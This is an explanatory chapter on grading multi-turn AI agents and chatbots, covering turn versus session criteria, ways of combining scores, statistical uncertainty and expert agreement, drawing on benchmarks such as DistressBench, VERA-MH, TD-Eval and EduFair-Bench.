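In one problem, Gerald and Julia divide $100 in the ratio 3:2, and Gerald spends $10 of his share. When the student says "I don't understand", the tutor should ask what is unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the tutor, guessed instead, and broke another rule by asking two questions at once. At the end, the student correctly answered $50, but the tutor asked for the first step of the calculation instead of accepting the answer. Claude still passed 25 of 29 checks, or 86.2%. A developer who saw only that figure would not know that the tutor had failed to accept a correct answer.

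Two tutors with the same overall score can have quite different faults. The comparison below uses different instructions for the two models, so it doesn't show which model teaches better.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, short instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, all twelve rules in its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73% | 73% |
| Asks what an unclear message means | 2% | 31% |
| Explains and adapts | 92% | 82% |
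| Accepts a correct answer and sums up | 63% | 31% |

Asking about unclear messages was the weakest skill for nearly every tutor. The best result was 47%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with all twelve rules, but it averaged 38% over five reruns. Gemini scored 31% on this rule at first and averaged 18% in the reruns, while its score for ending a problem properly barely changed. Scores for single rules can be less stable than the overall score.

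To test the judge, Mussabayev and colleagues generated 500 dialogues in which a tutor model was told either to follow or to break a particular rule. The judge was right in 84.4% of its 3,145 verdicts, where guessing would give 50%. It was always right on responding to emotion, but only 72 to 79% of the time on three other rules (explaining and adapting, not revealing information, and giving hints in small portions). Those three rules account for 38% of the verdicts, and the judge's accuracy on each is below the 80% per rule that the researchers recommend before using a judge. The judge also tended to be too strict.

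A rule can be clear to the judge but still debatable as a teaching practice. The student in the Gerald problem said "I'm stuck" and asked for help just before giving the right answer, and many good teachers would want to know how the student got it.

The design also makes these conversations a poor basis for session criteria. The simulated student has to act out its assigned situation even when the tutor has asked a direct question, so the student's progress is weak evidence of how well the tutor taught. All nine situations are also equally common in these conversations, so the overall score doesn't estimate how the tutor would do with ordinary students. An evaluator who knows how often each situation occurs in real use can reweight the results.

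### Grading whole sessions

*ToolTurns* grades each conversation both as a whole and request by request. In one of its 2,620 problems, a simulated user asks when the big game is and reveals the sport, city, team and month only as the agent asks questions. The user then makes two follow-up requests that build on what the agent has found. A judge rates the whole conversation on five aspects, each weighted 0.20: correctness, consistency with the tool results, relevance, efficiency and adaptability. The judge also decides separately whether the agent fully met each of the three requests.

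The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, met 69.6% of requests but met all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. The rankings by rubric score and by success rate were only weakly correlated (0.23). GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rubric score of the nine agents, 0.817, but the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%. In one conversation, it scored 0.925 on the rubric and met none of the requests.

Much of its advantage came from efficiency. It made the fewest tool calls, 3.6 per conversation, but an agent that gives up early also makes few calls. The correctness scores did not reveal the problem either, because they measure whether the answer agrees with the evidence from the tools. An agent that honestly reports finding nothing can be correct without helping the user. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4-mini were almost level on correctness (0.866 and 0.861), although their success rates were 13 points apart.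 A sensible fix would be to give credit for efficiency only when the agent has reached the goal, and to treat it as not applicable otherwise.

Safety calls for a different kind of session criterion. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. It grades the whole conversation because a user may disclose the risk indirectly after many turns, and because a reply that is harmless once can become harmful if the chatbot keeps repeating it without addressing the danger.

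A language model plays 100 invented users. Clinicians set the proportions at 30% each for high, medium and low risk, with 10% at no risk as a control group. Software randomly assigned other characteristics, such as age, isolation and willingness to disclose. Language models drafted the life stories and opening lines, and clinicians checked the results. Each user has two conversations with the chatbot, each up to 30 turns long.

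Belli and colleagues apply the same rubric to every conversation. It has five dimensions: detecting possible risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and keeping to the limits of what an AI should do. DistressBench could set criteria for each conversation because clinicians had written the user's messages in advance, but nobody can write such criteria for a conversation that doesn't exist yet.

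The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failures in each dimension. The first failure it finds sets the rating for that dimension, and the judge moves on to the next dimension. Suppose a user mentions in passing that nobody would miss them, and the chatbot is kind but never asks what they mean. The judge would give the worst rating for confirming risk, and a developer could see which question led to it. The developer would not see any lesser failures in the same dimension unless the judge answered every question.

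For dangerous acts, it makes sense to score the session by its worst failure, because an average can hide it. If a chatbot gives 19 harmless replies and one that describes a method of suicide, its turn scores could still average 95%. Other parts of the rubric need only one good reply. To confirm risk, the chatbot has to ask at least one clear, direct question about safety when there is reason to. The published summary gives no deadline for asking it, so the experts would need to add a turn criterion if promptness matters.

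Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested an earlier version on 90 conversations with three chatbots. The judge gave the worst rating for confirming risk in half of them. The researchers made every conversation end with the chatbot's reply. Otherwise, a chatbot could fail because the user disclosed something in the last message and it had no chance to respond.

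"Not relevant" applies to whole conversations here. When the user shows no sign of risk and the chatbot raises no false alarm, the judge marks all five dimensions as not relevant. Belli and colleagues exclude these ratings from the percentages for each dimension, so harmless conversations can't improve a chatbot's safety record. But if the judge misses a subtle hint that the chatbot also missed, all five percentages leave out a serious failure. The report for each chatbot lists the share of conversations marked not relevant, and an unexpectedly high share would be a reason to read some of them.

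The invented user's assigned risk level is an unreliable basis for deciding relevance. In the earlier version, clinicians who read the conversations chose the assigned level in only 71.6% of their ratings, and most mismatches were towards lower risk. Some simulated users evidently never expressed the danger described in their instructions, and it would be unfair to fail a chatbot for missing something that nobody said.

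### Grading across several sessions

Some goals take longer than one conversation. *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 369 published reports of counselling in China. Each client has a series of usually six to ten sessions, in which the counsellor assesses the problem, works on it, and then helps the client keep up the progress. The same placement test works for these series. A rater who has the earlier transcripts can judge straight away whether the counsellor remembered last week's exercise, but has to wait until the end of the series to judge whether the client recovered.

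The benchmark has 18 measures, half about the counsellor and half about the client. Most are existing psychological scales, and some apply only to a particular type of therapy. A language model fills them in from the transcripts. To measure clients' progress, Pan and colleagues also subtract each session's score from the next one's and average the differences. Scores on a depression scale fell by an average of 0.45 from one session to the next.

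A language model wrote the conversations from the case reports, following a treatment plan for each client, so the improvement was planned and is not evidence that an AI counsellor helped anyone. Pan and colleagues use the figure to compare their dialogues with other collections, and for that purpose it shows that the clients in their dialogues change in the expected direction.

The average change also leaves out the scores between the first session and the last, because they cancel when the differences are added up. A client whose depression scores go 20, 16, 12 has an average change of −4, and so does one whose scores go 20, 28, 12. The second client got much worse before getting better, and a counsellor's supervisor would want to know about the 28 as soon as it happened.

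## Combining judgements into one score and comparing systems

A rater who applies four criteria to each of four replies gives sixteen verdicts, plus one for each session criterion. To compare agents, an evaluator has to combine these verdicts into one score per session and then average the scores over many sessions. The method of combining and averaging can change which agent ranks first.

### One criterion over several turns

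When a rater applies the same criterion to all n replies in a session, the verdicts are ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the headache session, the verdicts on "gives safe advice" are 1, 0, 0, 1.

| Rule | Formula | Question it answers | "Gives safe advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn | ℓₙ | Did the last reply meet the criterion? | Pass |
| Any turn | max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) | Did the agent ever meet it? | Pass |
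| Every turn | min(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) | Did the agent always meet it? | Fail |

Any-turn credit suits things an agent needs to do only once, such as asking about other medicines. Prohibitions need the every-turn rule. Any-turn credit makes no sense for safety, because one harmless reply doesn't make up for a dangerous one. Last-turn credit isn't much better, since an agent that gave a dangerous reply earlier can pass just because the user's last question was about something else.

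A rubric can therefore specify a rule for each criterion, just as it specifies a weight. Using one rule for every criterion gives odd results. With either last-turn or any-turn credit, the headache agent passes all four turn criteria and scores 1.00, but with the every-turn rule it passes only clarity and scores 0.25.

DistressBench uses last-turn credit. Rein and colleagues compared it with any-turn credit on 41 multi-turn conversations that clinicians had also graded, which gave them 1,500 verdicts. In the any-turn version, every reply still had to meet the criteria against harmful content. Switching to any-turn credit changed 202 of the LLM judges' verdicts (13.5%), 193 of them from fail to pass. The judges agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict 91.2% of the time under last-turn credit and 83.2% under any-turn credit. These figures imply that about 161 of the changed verdicts moved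 away from the clinicians' and about 41 moved towards them.

This doesn't show that last-turn credit is right, because the researchers had told the clinicians to grade the last reply, and judges who follow the same instruction will agree with them more. If the clinicians had been told to credit anything the agent said, any-turn credit would probably have matched their grades better. Rein and colleagues recognise this and treat the comparison only as a check that the judges applied the rule correctly. A fair test would need reliable clinician grades for every turn, which researchers could then combine under either rule. The team collected turn ratings, but the clinicians agreed too little for them to be usable.

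The argument for last-turn credit is that the user is left with the last reply, but this scoring ignores help given earlier. Rein and colleagues also read 120 multi-turn conversations in which the model had recognised the crisis and then missed a criterion for resources. In 25 of them, the model had pointed the user to human help in an earlier turn and not repeated it at the end. Last-turn credit doesn't count that help, although in a text chat the phone number is still on the screen a few lines up. Repeating the number has some value because someone in crisis may not scroll back, but an agent that gives it once is clearly better than one that never does. An evaluator needs both verdicts to tell these two agents apart.

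The choice affects comparisons as well as absolute scores, because any-turn credit raised some models' scores more than others'.

### From turn scores to a session score

An evaluator can instead score each reply and then combine the turn scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The table shows the results of four common rules for the headache agent, whose scores were 1.00, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.00, and for an invented steady agent that scores 0.75 on every reply.

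| Rule | Formula | Question it answers | Headache agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) ÷ n | How good is a typical reply? | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | min(s₁, …, sₙ) | How bad was the worst reply? | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Last | sₙ | How good was the reply the user was left with? | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Weighted mean | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ | How good were the replies if some count for more? | 0.775 | 0.75 |

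The weights in the last row are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the headache agent's score is 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.775. The two agents tie on the mean. The steady agent scores much higher on the minimum, and the headache agent scores higher on the other two rules. None of the four rules detects that the headache agent never withdrew the ibuprofen advice, so that still needs its own session criterion.

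*Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* uses the same kind of rising weights, in proportion to each turn's position, as one of four simple baselines. Two others are the mean and the last turn. The fourth calls a dialogue defective if either of those is bad enough to meet a threshold of 0.5, on a scale where higher means worse. It would not call the headache session defective, because the session's scores convert to defect scores of 0, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which give a mean of 0.25 and a last turn of 0.

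*Soda-Eval* (2024) argues for taking the minimum score, since a dialogue with a critical error can hardly be good. But when its researchers tried this, most of their dialogues scored 2, so the rule does little to distinguish systems that all make occasional mistakes.

Using the minimum also biases scores against long conversations. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of a serious fault, about 19% of four-turn conversations and 64% of twenty-turn conversations will contain one. Any-turn credit has the opposite bias, because a longer conversation gives the agent more chances to pass. Under either rule, an evaluator should compare agents on conversations of similar length.

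A smaller problem is that fixed turn weights lower the scores of conversations that end early. If a conversation planned for four turns stops after three, the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 add up to only 0.6, so even a perfect agent can't score higher than that. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark with conversations of up to ten turns, computes new weights for each conversation's actual length.

### Which rule matches people's overall ratings?

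One way to choose between these rules is to see which best predicts how people rate whole conversations. The best predictor seems to depend on who rates them.

*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) studied 687 spoken conversations between real users and a conversational agent. Each user rated the conversation at the end. An annotator later marked whether each reply had a problem and graded the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The average of the reply marks correlated reasonably well with the annotator's overall grades, but not with the users' own ratings. The paper gives no coefficients for either finding.

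Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that the annotator could reread the conversation, while a user who had only heard it might have forgotten parts. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation for half of the result is that the annotator gave both the turn marks and the overall grade, and people tend to be consistent with themselves. The users may also have cared about things the turn marks left out, such as whether they enjoyed the topic.

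*What is wrong with you?* (2022), a follow-up, avoids the problem of one person giving both ratings by having different crowdworkers rate the replies and the whole dialogues in its written conversations. The correlation between the average turn rating and the overall rating was 0.45, so the average turn rating accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in overall ratings. Crowdworkers' ratings are noisy, which lowers the correlation, so the real relationship is probably somewhat stronger. It is still far too weak for an evaluator to substitute one rating for the other.

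In Magee's evaluation of an AI tutor, language models acted as tutor, learner and judge, so the overlap between turn and session scores is weak evidence about what people would think.

Later turns may affect raters' overall scores more than earlier ones. Ghazarian and colleagues found that later replies in a conversation had more effect on its overall score. Smith and colleagues had people rate each reply while chatting and then rate the whole conversation. When the researchers used the turn ratings to predict the final rating, later turns generally had larger coefficients, possibly because people remembered them better.

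*Enjoy Your Talk* takes the opposite view, citing a 2025 finding by Gooding and Grefenstette that early turns disproportionately affect how people perceive an interaction. It tests turn weights as a variation on its main design. Reversing the weights in the headache example, so that the first reply counts for 0.4 and the last for 0.1, lowers the score from 0.775 to 0.725. Researchers can also fit the weights to data. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) predicts satisfaction with a session from satisfaction with its turns, and compares position-based weights with equal ones.

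Like criteria learned from user feedback, fitted weights are better for measuring satisfaction than safety, because they reproduce the gaps in people's memory.

### TD-Eval: two scores side by side

Some methods use both levels without combining them into one score. *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents one for agents that do tasks such as booking restaurants and flights. The paper starts with a failure of the usual measures, which check whether the user ends up with the right result. In one conversation, the agent recommended a restaurant even though its database search had found nothing. Later turns overwrote the mistake, and the conversation scored 100%.

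TD-Eval works in two steps:

1. An LLM judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it fits the conversation, whether it agrees with the database and whether it follows the company's rules.
2. A judge compares whole conversations by two agents on the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. The results feed an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Every agent starts at 1000 and gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

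The turn ratings and the comparisons of whole conversations ranked the models differently. Among the seven models with both kinds of score, Llama 3.1 405B had the second-highest average turn rating, 4.39 against 4.47 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but came no higher than fourth in the whole-conversation comparisons. The exact order in those comparisons is uncertain because the paper contains two sets of Elo ratings, one with Mistral Large second and the other with GPT-4o second. Both sets put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and GPT-3.5 Turbo last, so the top and bottom places are more trustworthy than those in between.

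Keeping the scores separate lets a developer use the turn ratings to find faults and the Elo ratings to choose a model. However, an Elo rating only measures how an agent compares with the others, so one agent will still rank first even if they all recommend ibuprofen to someone on a blood thinner.

### STARe: serious faults first

An average lets good qualities compensate for bad ones. Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues (2026), in *Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)*, describe a stricter method, which eBay uses for its shopping assistant. It grades each reply in order:

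1. A judge looks for critical faults, such as forgetting what the user said, inventing facts or breaking policy. Any one of them makes the reply Bad.
2. If there are none, another judge works out what kind of request the user made and rates the content as Bad, Acceptable or Excellent for that kind of request.
3. If the content is Excellent, a third judge checks tone, structure and similar matters. A fault here lowers the grade to Acceptable but no further.

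A reply that invents a return policy therefore fails even if it is polite, and a clumsy tone alone doesn't make a correct reply fail. In the headache session, reply 2 would be rated Bad for ignoring the user's bad night, however clear it was, whereas averaging the criteria still gave it 0.25 for clarity.

STARe uses the conversation history to grade a single reply, and it has no rule for scoring a session. A team could add one, for example by failing any session with a Bad reply, but that rule would have the same bias against long conversations as taking the minimum. There is modest evidence that the faults matter to users. Errors found by the judges were 1.63 times as common in conversations with negative feedback as in those with positive feedback. Singh and colleagues advise caution about this figure because only a small share of users left feedback.

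### SKG-Eval: an average with a trend

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) combines its scores into one session score and is designed to catch contradictions between turns. A language model extracts the claims in each reply, and software adds them to a graph of everything the agent has said so far. Each reply then gets separate scores between 0 and 1 for relevance to the user's message (usually weighted 0.5), connection to the earlier conversation (0.2) and absence of contradictions (0.3).

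In one example, the agent first says that skipping breakfast slows the metabolism and three turns later says it has no effect. The later reply scores 0.80 for relevance, 1 for connection and 0.05 for absence of contradictions. The weighted average is 0.615, which would pass. Shil and Samui therefore cap the score of any reply with a clear contradiction at 0.40, for much the same reason that STARe checks for critical faults first.

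The method doesn't penalise changes that the user asks for, such as a new slogan for a coffee brand. But this exception depends on the user's message, so the software might still cap the score of a reply in which the headache agent withdrew its ibuprofen advice without being asked.

The turn scores become a session score through this formula:

**session score = weighted mean + (n ÷ 4) × slope**

Each turn's weight is about 10.5% larger than the previous one's. The slope is the average change in score per turn, taken from a line fitted to the turn scores with the same weights. Software then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Because the slope is multiplied by the number of turns, a slow decline over a long conversation lowers the score about as much as a fast decline over a short one.

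A four-turn session with scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.86, while one with the same scores in reverse gets 0.64, although both have a mean of 0.75. The headache agent's scores have a weighted mean of 0.757 and a slope of 0.070, which gives 0.83. The steady agent gets 0.75, so the formula ranks the headache agent higher for recovering from a bad reply that the steady agent never gave.

Shil and Samui argue that a plain average is too lenient on conversations that get worse, and their tests offer some support. On MultiChallenge, their session scores, which give later turns more weight, had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings. Weighting all turns equally lowered the correlation to 0.70. Replacing their contradiction detector with a more conventional one lowered it from 0.74 to 0.65. On this evidence, a team with limited time should work on detecting faults before refining the averaging.

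A trend can still be worth reporting separately. Magee's evaluation measures how much each tutor's score changes between its first and last turns. In one ten-turn scenario with a disengaged learner, tutors instructed to treat the learner as an independent thinker started 12 points ahead of ordinary tutors and finished 35 points ahead. An average would have hidden most of that growth. Two eight-turn scenarios and the shorter dialogues showed no such difference in improvement. Like the average change in PsychEval, this measure ignores everything between the first score and the last, so the headache session scores zero on it.

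### Uneven sessions and empty replies

Once each session has a score, the evaluator has to average over sessions, and session length matters again. Suppose an agent has one session of 2 turns with a mean of 1.00 and another of 18 turns with a mean of 0.50. Averaging the two sessions gives 0.75, the score of the average conversation. Pooling all 20 turns gives 0.55, the score of the average reply. If long sessions tend to go wrong, pooling will lower every agent's score, and the drop will be largest for agents with more long sessions.

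Missing replies, which DistressBench scores as zero, can change a ranking. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty last reply in 7.5% of attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 in 1.7%, apparently because of a content filter. The newer Fable 5.1 scored higher on the full benchmark (0.716 against 0.694), but Fable 5 scored higher on the 668 conversations that both versions answered (0.749 against 0.726).

Both comparisons are correct. A user choosing between the two versions would want the first result. A developer who wants to know whether the advice improved needs the second, because it shows that the newer version answered more often but not better. An evaluator should report both how often an agent replied and how good its replies were.

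### How certain is the difference?

An evaluator with 100 sessions of 8 turns has 800 turn scores, but these contain less information than 800 unrelated scores. Turns in the same session share a user and a problem, and an early mistake often affects later replies. If the first few replies in a session are poor, the rest probably will be too, and grading them adds little information.

Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

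**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

Here m is the number of turns per session, and ρ is the correlation between turns in the same session. ρ is 0 if turns in the same session are no more alike than turns from different sessions, and 1 if they are all the same. With 8 turns per session and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, so the 800 turns are worth about 800 / 3.1 ≈ 258 independent ones.

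If 75% of the replies pass a criterion, treating all 800 as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The correct margin, which accounts for the design effect, is about 5.3 points. An evaluator who ignores the design effect may well conclude that one system is better when the difference could easily be due to chance.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of turns among sessions. With the same ρ, the same 800 turns split into 200 sessions of 4 are worth about 421 independent turns. Making the 100 sessions longer helps less and less, and they can never be worth more than about 333 independent turns. Adding sessions is usually better than lengthening them, unless the evaluator is looking for faults that only appear late in a conversation.

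In practice, ρ differs between criteria, sessions vary in length, and neighbouring turns are often more alike than distant ones. An evaluator can avoid these complications with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw 100 sessions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping all the turns of each session together.
2. Calculate the agent's overall score on this new set.
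3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The evaluator should resample whole sessions, because resampling single turns would treat them as independent and make the range too narrow. Shil and Samui resample complete conversations 1,000 times, and Rein and colleagues resample DistressBench's conversations 10,000 times. If sessions come in groups, the evaluator should resample the groups. In VERA-MH, for example, each invented user has two conversations with the chatbot, so the evaluator should resample users.

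When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should use the same draw of tasks for both and calculate the difference between their scores each time. Hard tasks lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared variation. Suppose two agents differ by 0.05 over 100 tasks, each agent's session scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6. If the evaluator treats the two sets as unrelated, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.07, so the agents could be equal. Pairing the scores reduces the margin to about 0.04, which is small enough to tell the agents apart.

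Even with this method and 718 conversations, Rein and colleagues could separate only 11 of the 24 pairs of neighbours in their ranking of 25 models. They therefore group the models into 12 bands and advise against comparisons within a band. The bands reflect the evidence much better than a list from 1 to 25, but the two largest contain seven models each, and scores in one of them run from 0.736 down to 0.712. Several undetectable gaps can add up to a detectable one, so the first and seventh models in that band may differ. It would be better to test that pair directly when choosing between them.

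Resampling sessions measures only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of them. If the same LLM judge graded every session and is too lenient towards long replies, every resample will contain that bias. The range of resampled scores will therefore look too narrow, and collecting another thousand sessions will narrow it further without correcting the bias.

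## Checking whether experts agree

Resampling sessions treats the grades as fixed, but a second expert might have failed many of the replies that the first one passed, in which case the ranking could depend on who did the grading. An evaluator can check this by having two or more experts grade the same replies separately. *Reliability* is the extent to which such independent grades agree.

### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

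Raw agreement is the share of judgements on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither has read the replies. Agreement coefficients therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both have this form:

**coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

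They differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. For two raters and a yes-or-no criterion, the estimates are:

- **Kappa:** ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the shares of replies that each rater passes
- **AC1:** 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of a and b

When both raters pass nearly everything, kappa's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0. Both columns of the invented example below have 100 judgements and 88% raw agreement.

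| | Half the replies are good | Nearly all the replies are good |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 44 | 86 |
| Both raters fail | 44 | 2 |
| Only the first rater passes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second rater passes | 6 | 6 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.50 | 0.853 |
| **Kappa** | **0.76** | **0.18** |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.50 | 0.147 |
| **AC1** | **0.76** | **0.86** |

In the right-hand column, each rater passes 92 replies, so chance agreement for kappa is 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.18. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one verdict makes up more than 60% of the total, and AC1 is the better choice in such cases.

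That advice is only partly right for grading safety. In the right-hand column, each rater fails eight replies, but they have only two in common. A second rater therefore confirms only a quarter of the fails the first one finds, compared with 88% in the left-hand column. This matters if the purpose of the rubric is to find bad replies. The low kappa reflects the disagreement, but the AC1 of 0.86 does not. It is best to report raw agreement, both coefficients and how often a second rater confirms the rarer verdict.

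*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 values can't be compared with kappa values, and that the usual verbal labels for kappa ("moderate", "substantial") don't suit AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. If the same labels were applied to both, their agreement would be moderate by kappa but substantial by AC1.

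Kappa can also be higher when the raters' pass rates differ, as *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI* describes. If the same rater had been stricter in all 12 splits in the right-hand column, raw agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would rise from 0.18 to 0.22. An evaluator should therefore also check whether one rater is consistently stricter.

### Other coefficients

Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. Studies with more raters or longer scales usually report one of three alternatives:

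- **Fleiss' kappa** is for three or more raters who choose between categories, with the same number of ratings for every reply.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** also works when some ratings are missing. On an ordered scale, it can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one.
- **The intraclass correlation (ICC)** is for numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies.

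The ICC has two versions that can give very different results. If one rater gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the consistency score is perfect because the order and spacing match. The absolute-agreement score is lower because the ratings differ by one point. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared AI judges with experts on empathy and helpfulness and reported ICCs between 0.73 and 0.91 for consistency but between 0.29 and 0.74 for absolute agreement.

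An ordinary correlation is also unaffected by a constant gap between raters' scores, which helps explain why the correlation between the Pittsburgh bus-line raters was so much higher than their kappa.

### DistressBench by dimension

For DistressBench, Rein and colleagues had three licensed clinicians grade replies by four models to 75 of the conversations. The clinicians worked separately, saw the whole conversation and applied each criterion to the last reply only. All three gave the same verdict on 75% of the 2,908 judgements. Fleiss' kappa was 0.640, and the three pairs of clinicians had nearly identical kappas (0.636 to 0.644), so no single clinician was an outlier.

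The last column of the table is calculated from the others. It estimates how often a second clinician would also fail a reply that the first had failed.

| Dimension | Share passed | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Fails confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable resources | 64% | 89.5% | 0.771 | 0.806 | 85% |
| De-escalation | 45% | 80.9% | 0.614 | 0.623 | 83% |
| Compassionate engagement | 75% | 79.7% | 0.457 | 0.675 | 59% |
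| Harmless response | 85% | 84.4% | 0.387 | 0.791 | 48% |
| Identification | 75% | 75.1% | 0.332 | 0.604 | 50% |
| Disclaimers | 5% | 92.8% | 0.274 | 0.920 | 96% |
| Moralization | 90% | 85.9% | 0.206 | 0.828 | 28% |

Rein and colleagues argue that the clinicians agreed most on disclaimers and moralization, even though kappa is low for both. This is true by AC1, but by raw agreement the clinicians agreed more on resources than on moralization. Low kappa is still misleading for disclaimers, because nearly all replies fail and the clinicians nearly always rate them as failing.

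Agreement is less reassuring for the other lopsided dimensions. Harmless response has an AC1 of 0.791, but when one clinician found something harmful in a reply, a second would have agreed only about half the time. For moralization, the second would have agreed little more than a quarter of the time. Clinicians can therefore agree that most replies are harmless without agreeing on which ones aren't. Agreement on resources and de-escalation is good by every measure, so a developer can rely on those scores much more.

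The overall kappa of 0.640 also overstates how well the clinicians agreed on a typical dimension, since the seven separate kappas average 0.434. Pooling raises the figure because it counts as agreement the clinicians' shared knowledge that disclaimers are usually missing and moralizing is rare. The average is a better guide to whether they could tell a good reply from a bad one on a given criterion.

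### The turn ratings that failed

Rein and colleagues also wanted to measure whether models get worse as a conversation goes on, which requires a grade for every reply. The same three clinicians graded 492 replies, the number in 164 three-turn conversations. They rated each reply safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and decided whether it could be sent to the user.

For the turn ratings, Fleiss' kappa was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for whether to send the reply, so the experts agreed about as often as they would by chance. On the same conversations, agreement on the criteria for the last reply had reached 0.64. The researchers withdrew their measure of decline and left the turn ratings out of the benchmark's scores, so DistressBench can't show at which turn a model goes wrong.

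The instructions printed in the paper tell clinicians to consider the conversation so far, and they list the options without defining them. Doctors who understand a reply equally well could therefore rate it differently. For example, the second reply in the headache conversation recommends ibuprofen before the user has mentioned a blood thinner. One doctor could call it safe because nothing known at that point rules ibuprofen out. Another could call it ambiguous because the agent should have asked first, and a third could call it unsafe because some users will take the tablet before anyone asks.

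### EduFair-Bench: the same unit with specific questions

In EduFair-Bench, Zhao and colleagues also graded every reply and got a very different result. Three researchers in AI for education labelled 180 tutor turns from 18 conversations without knowing which tutor wrote them or which group the student belonged to. Krippendorff's alpha was 1.00 for recognising mistakes and for gentle correction, 0.93 for giving away the answer, and 0.81 for both leading the student through steps and leaving a specific task.

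Most of the criteria came with a short series of questions for the rater. To decide whether a tutor is leading the student through smaller steps, the rater asks:

1. Does the turn contain a question or task for the student?
2. Is it specific?
3. Does the tutor leave it for the student to answer?
4. Does it move the student towards the solution?

A turn passes only if every answer is yes. "What happens when the coronary arteries get blocked?" passes when the problem depends on the answer, while "Have you heard of the coronary arteries?" fails because it only introduces the topic.

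The raters developed these rules over four workshops. In each, they labelled turns independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the rubric. Zhao and colleagues calculated the final figures from labels the raters gave after the rubric was frozen and before any further discussion, which is good practice.

However, the figures are probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, the raters refined the rubric using their disagreements on 18 conversations with 180 turns, apparently the same ones used to measure agreement. If so, they had already discussed some of the difficult cases, and new conversations would be a harder test. This would help explain why three people agreed perfectly on whether a correction was gentle, which would otherwise be remarkable. Even if agreement fell sharply on new conversations, it would still be far above 0.03.

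### Why did the clinicians disagree?

DistressBench and EduFair-Bench differ in subject, raters, questions and training, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. Other studies help to narrow it down.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if most ratings fall in one category. Rein and colleagues report only kappa for the turn ratings, so this kappa paradox could be part of the explanation. If the clinicians had rated 95% of replies safe and the rest unsafe, a kappa of 0.03 would mean raw agreement of about 91%. But a second clinician would confirm an unsafe rating only about 8% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, so the measure would still be useless for finding the turn where a conversation goes wrong. The same clinicians also reached a kappa of 0.387 on harmless content in last replies, even though 85% of those replies passed.

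**The turn as a unit.** EduFair-Bench is good evidence that raters can agree about single turns. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) supports this for empathy, which is more subjective. Trained lay raters judged four aspects of empathy in 50 single utterances, and the inter-rater ICCs were all at least 0.60.

Experts can also disagree badly when there is no earlier conversation. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 single replies to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. The ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, and best on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Turn-by-turn grading is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for poor agreement.

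The four workshops in EduFair-Bench surely helped raters agree, but preparation is not always enough. Jafari and colleagues gave their psychiatrists shared instructions and a calibrated rubric, yet the gaps between raters' scores reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One put safety first, another put keeping the user engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture.

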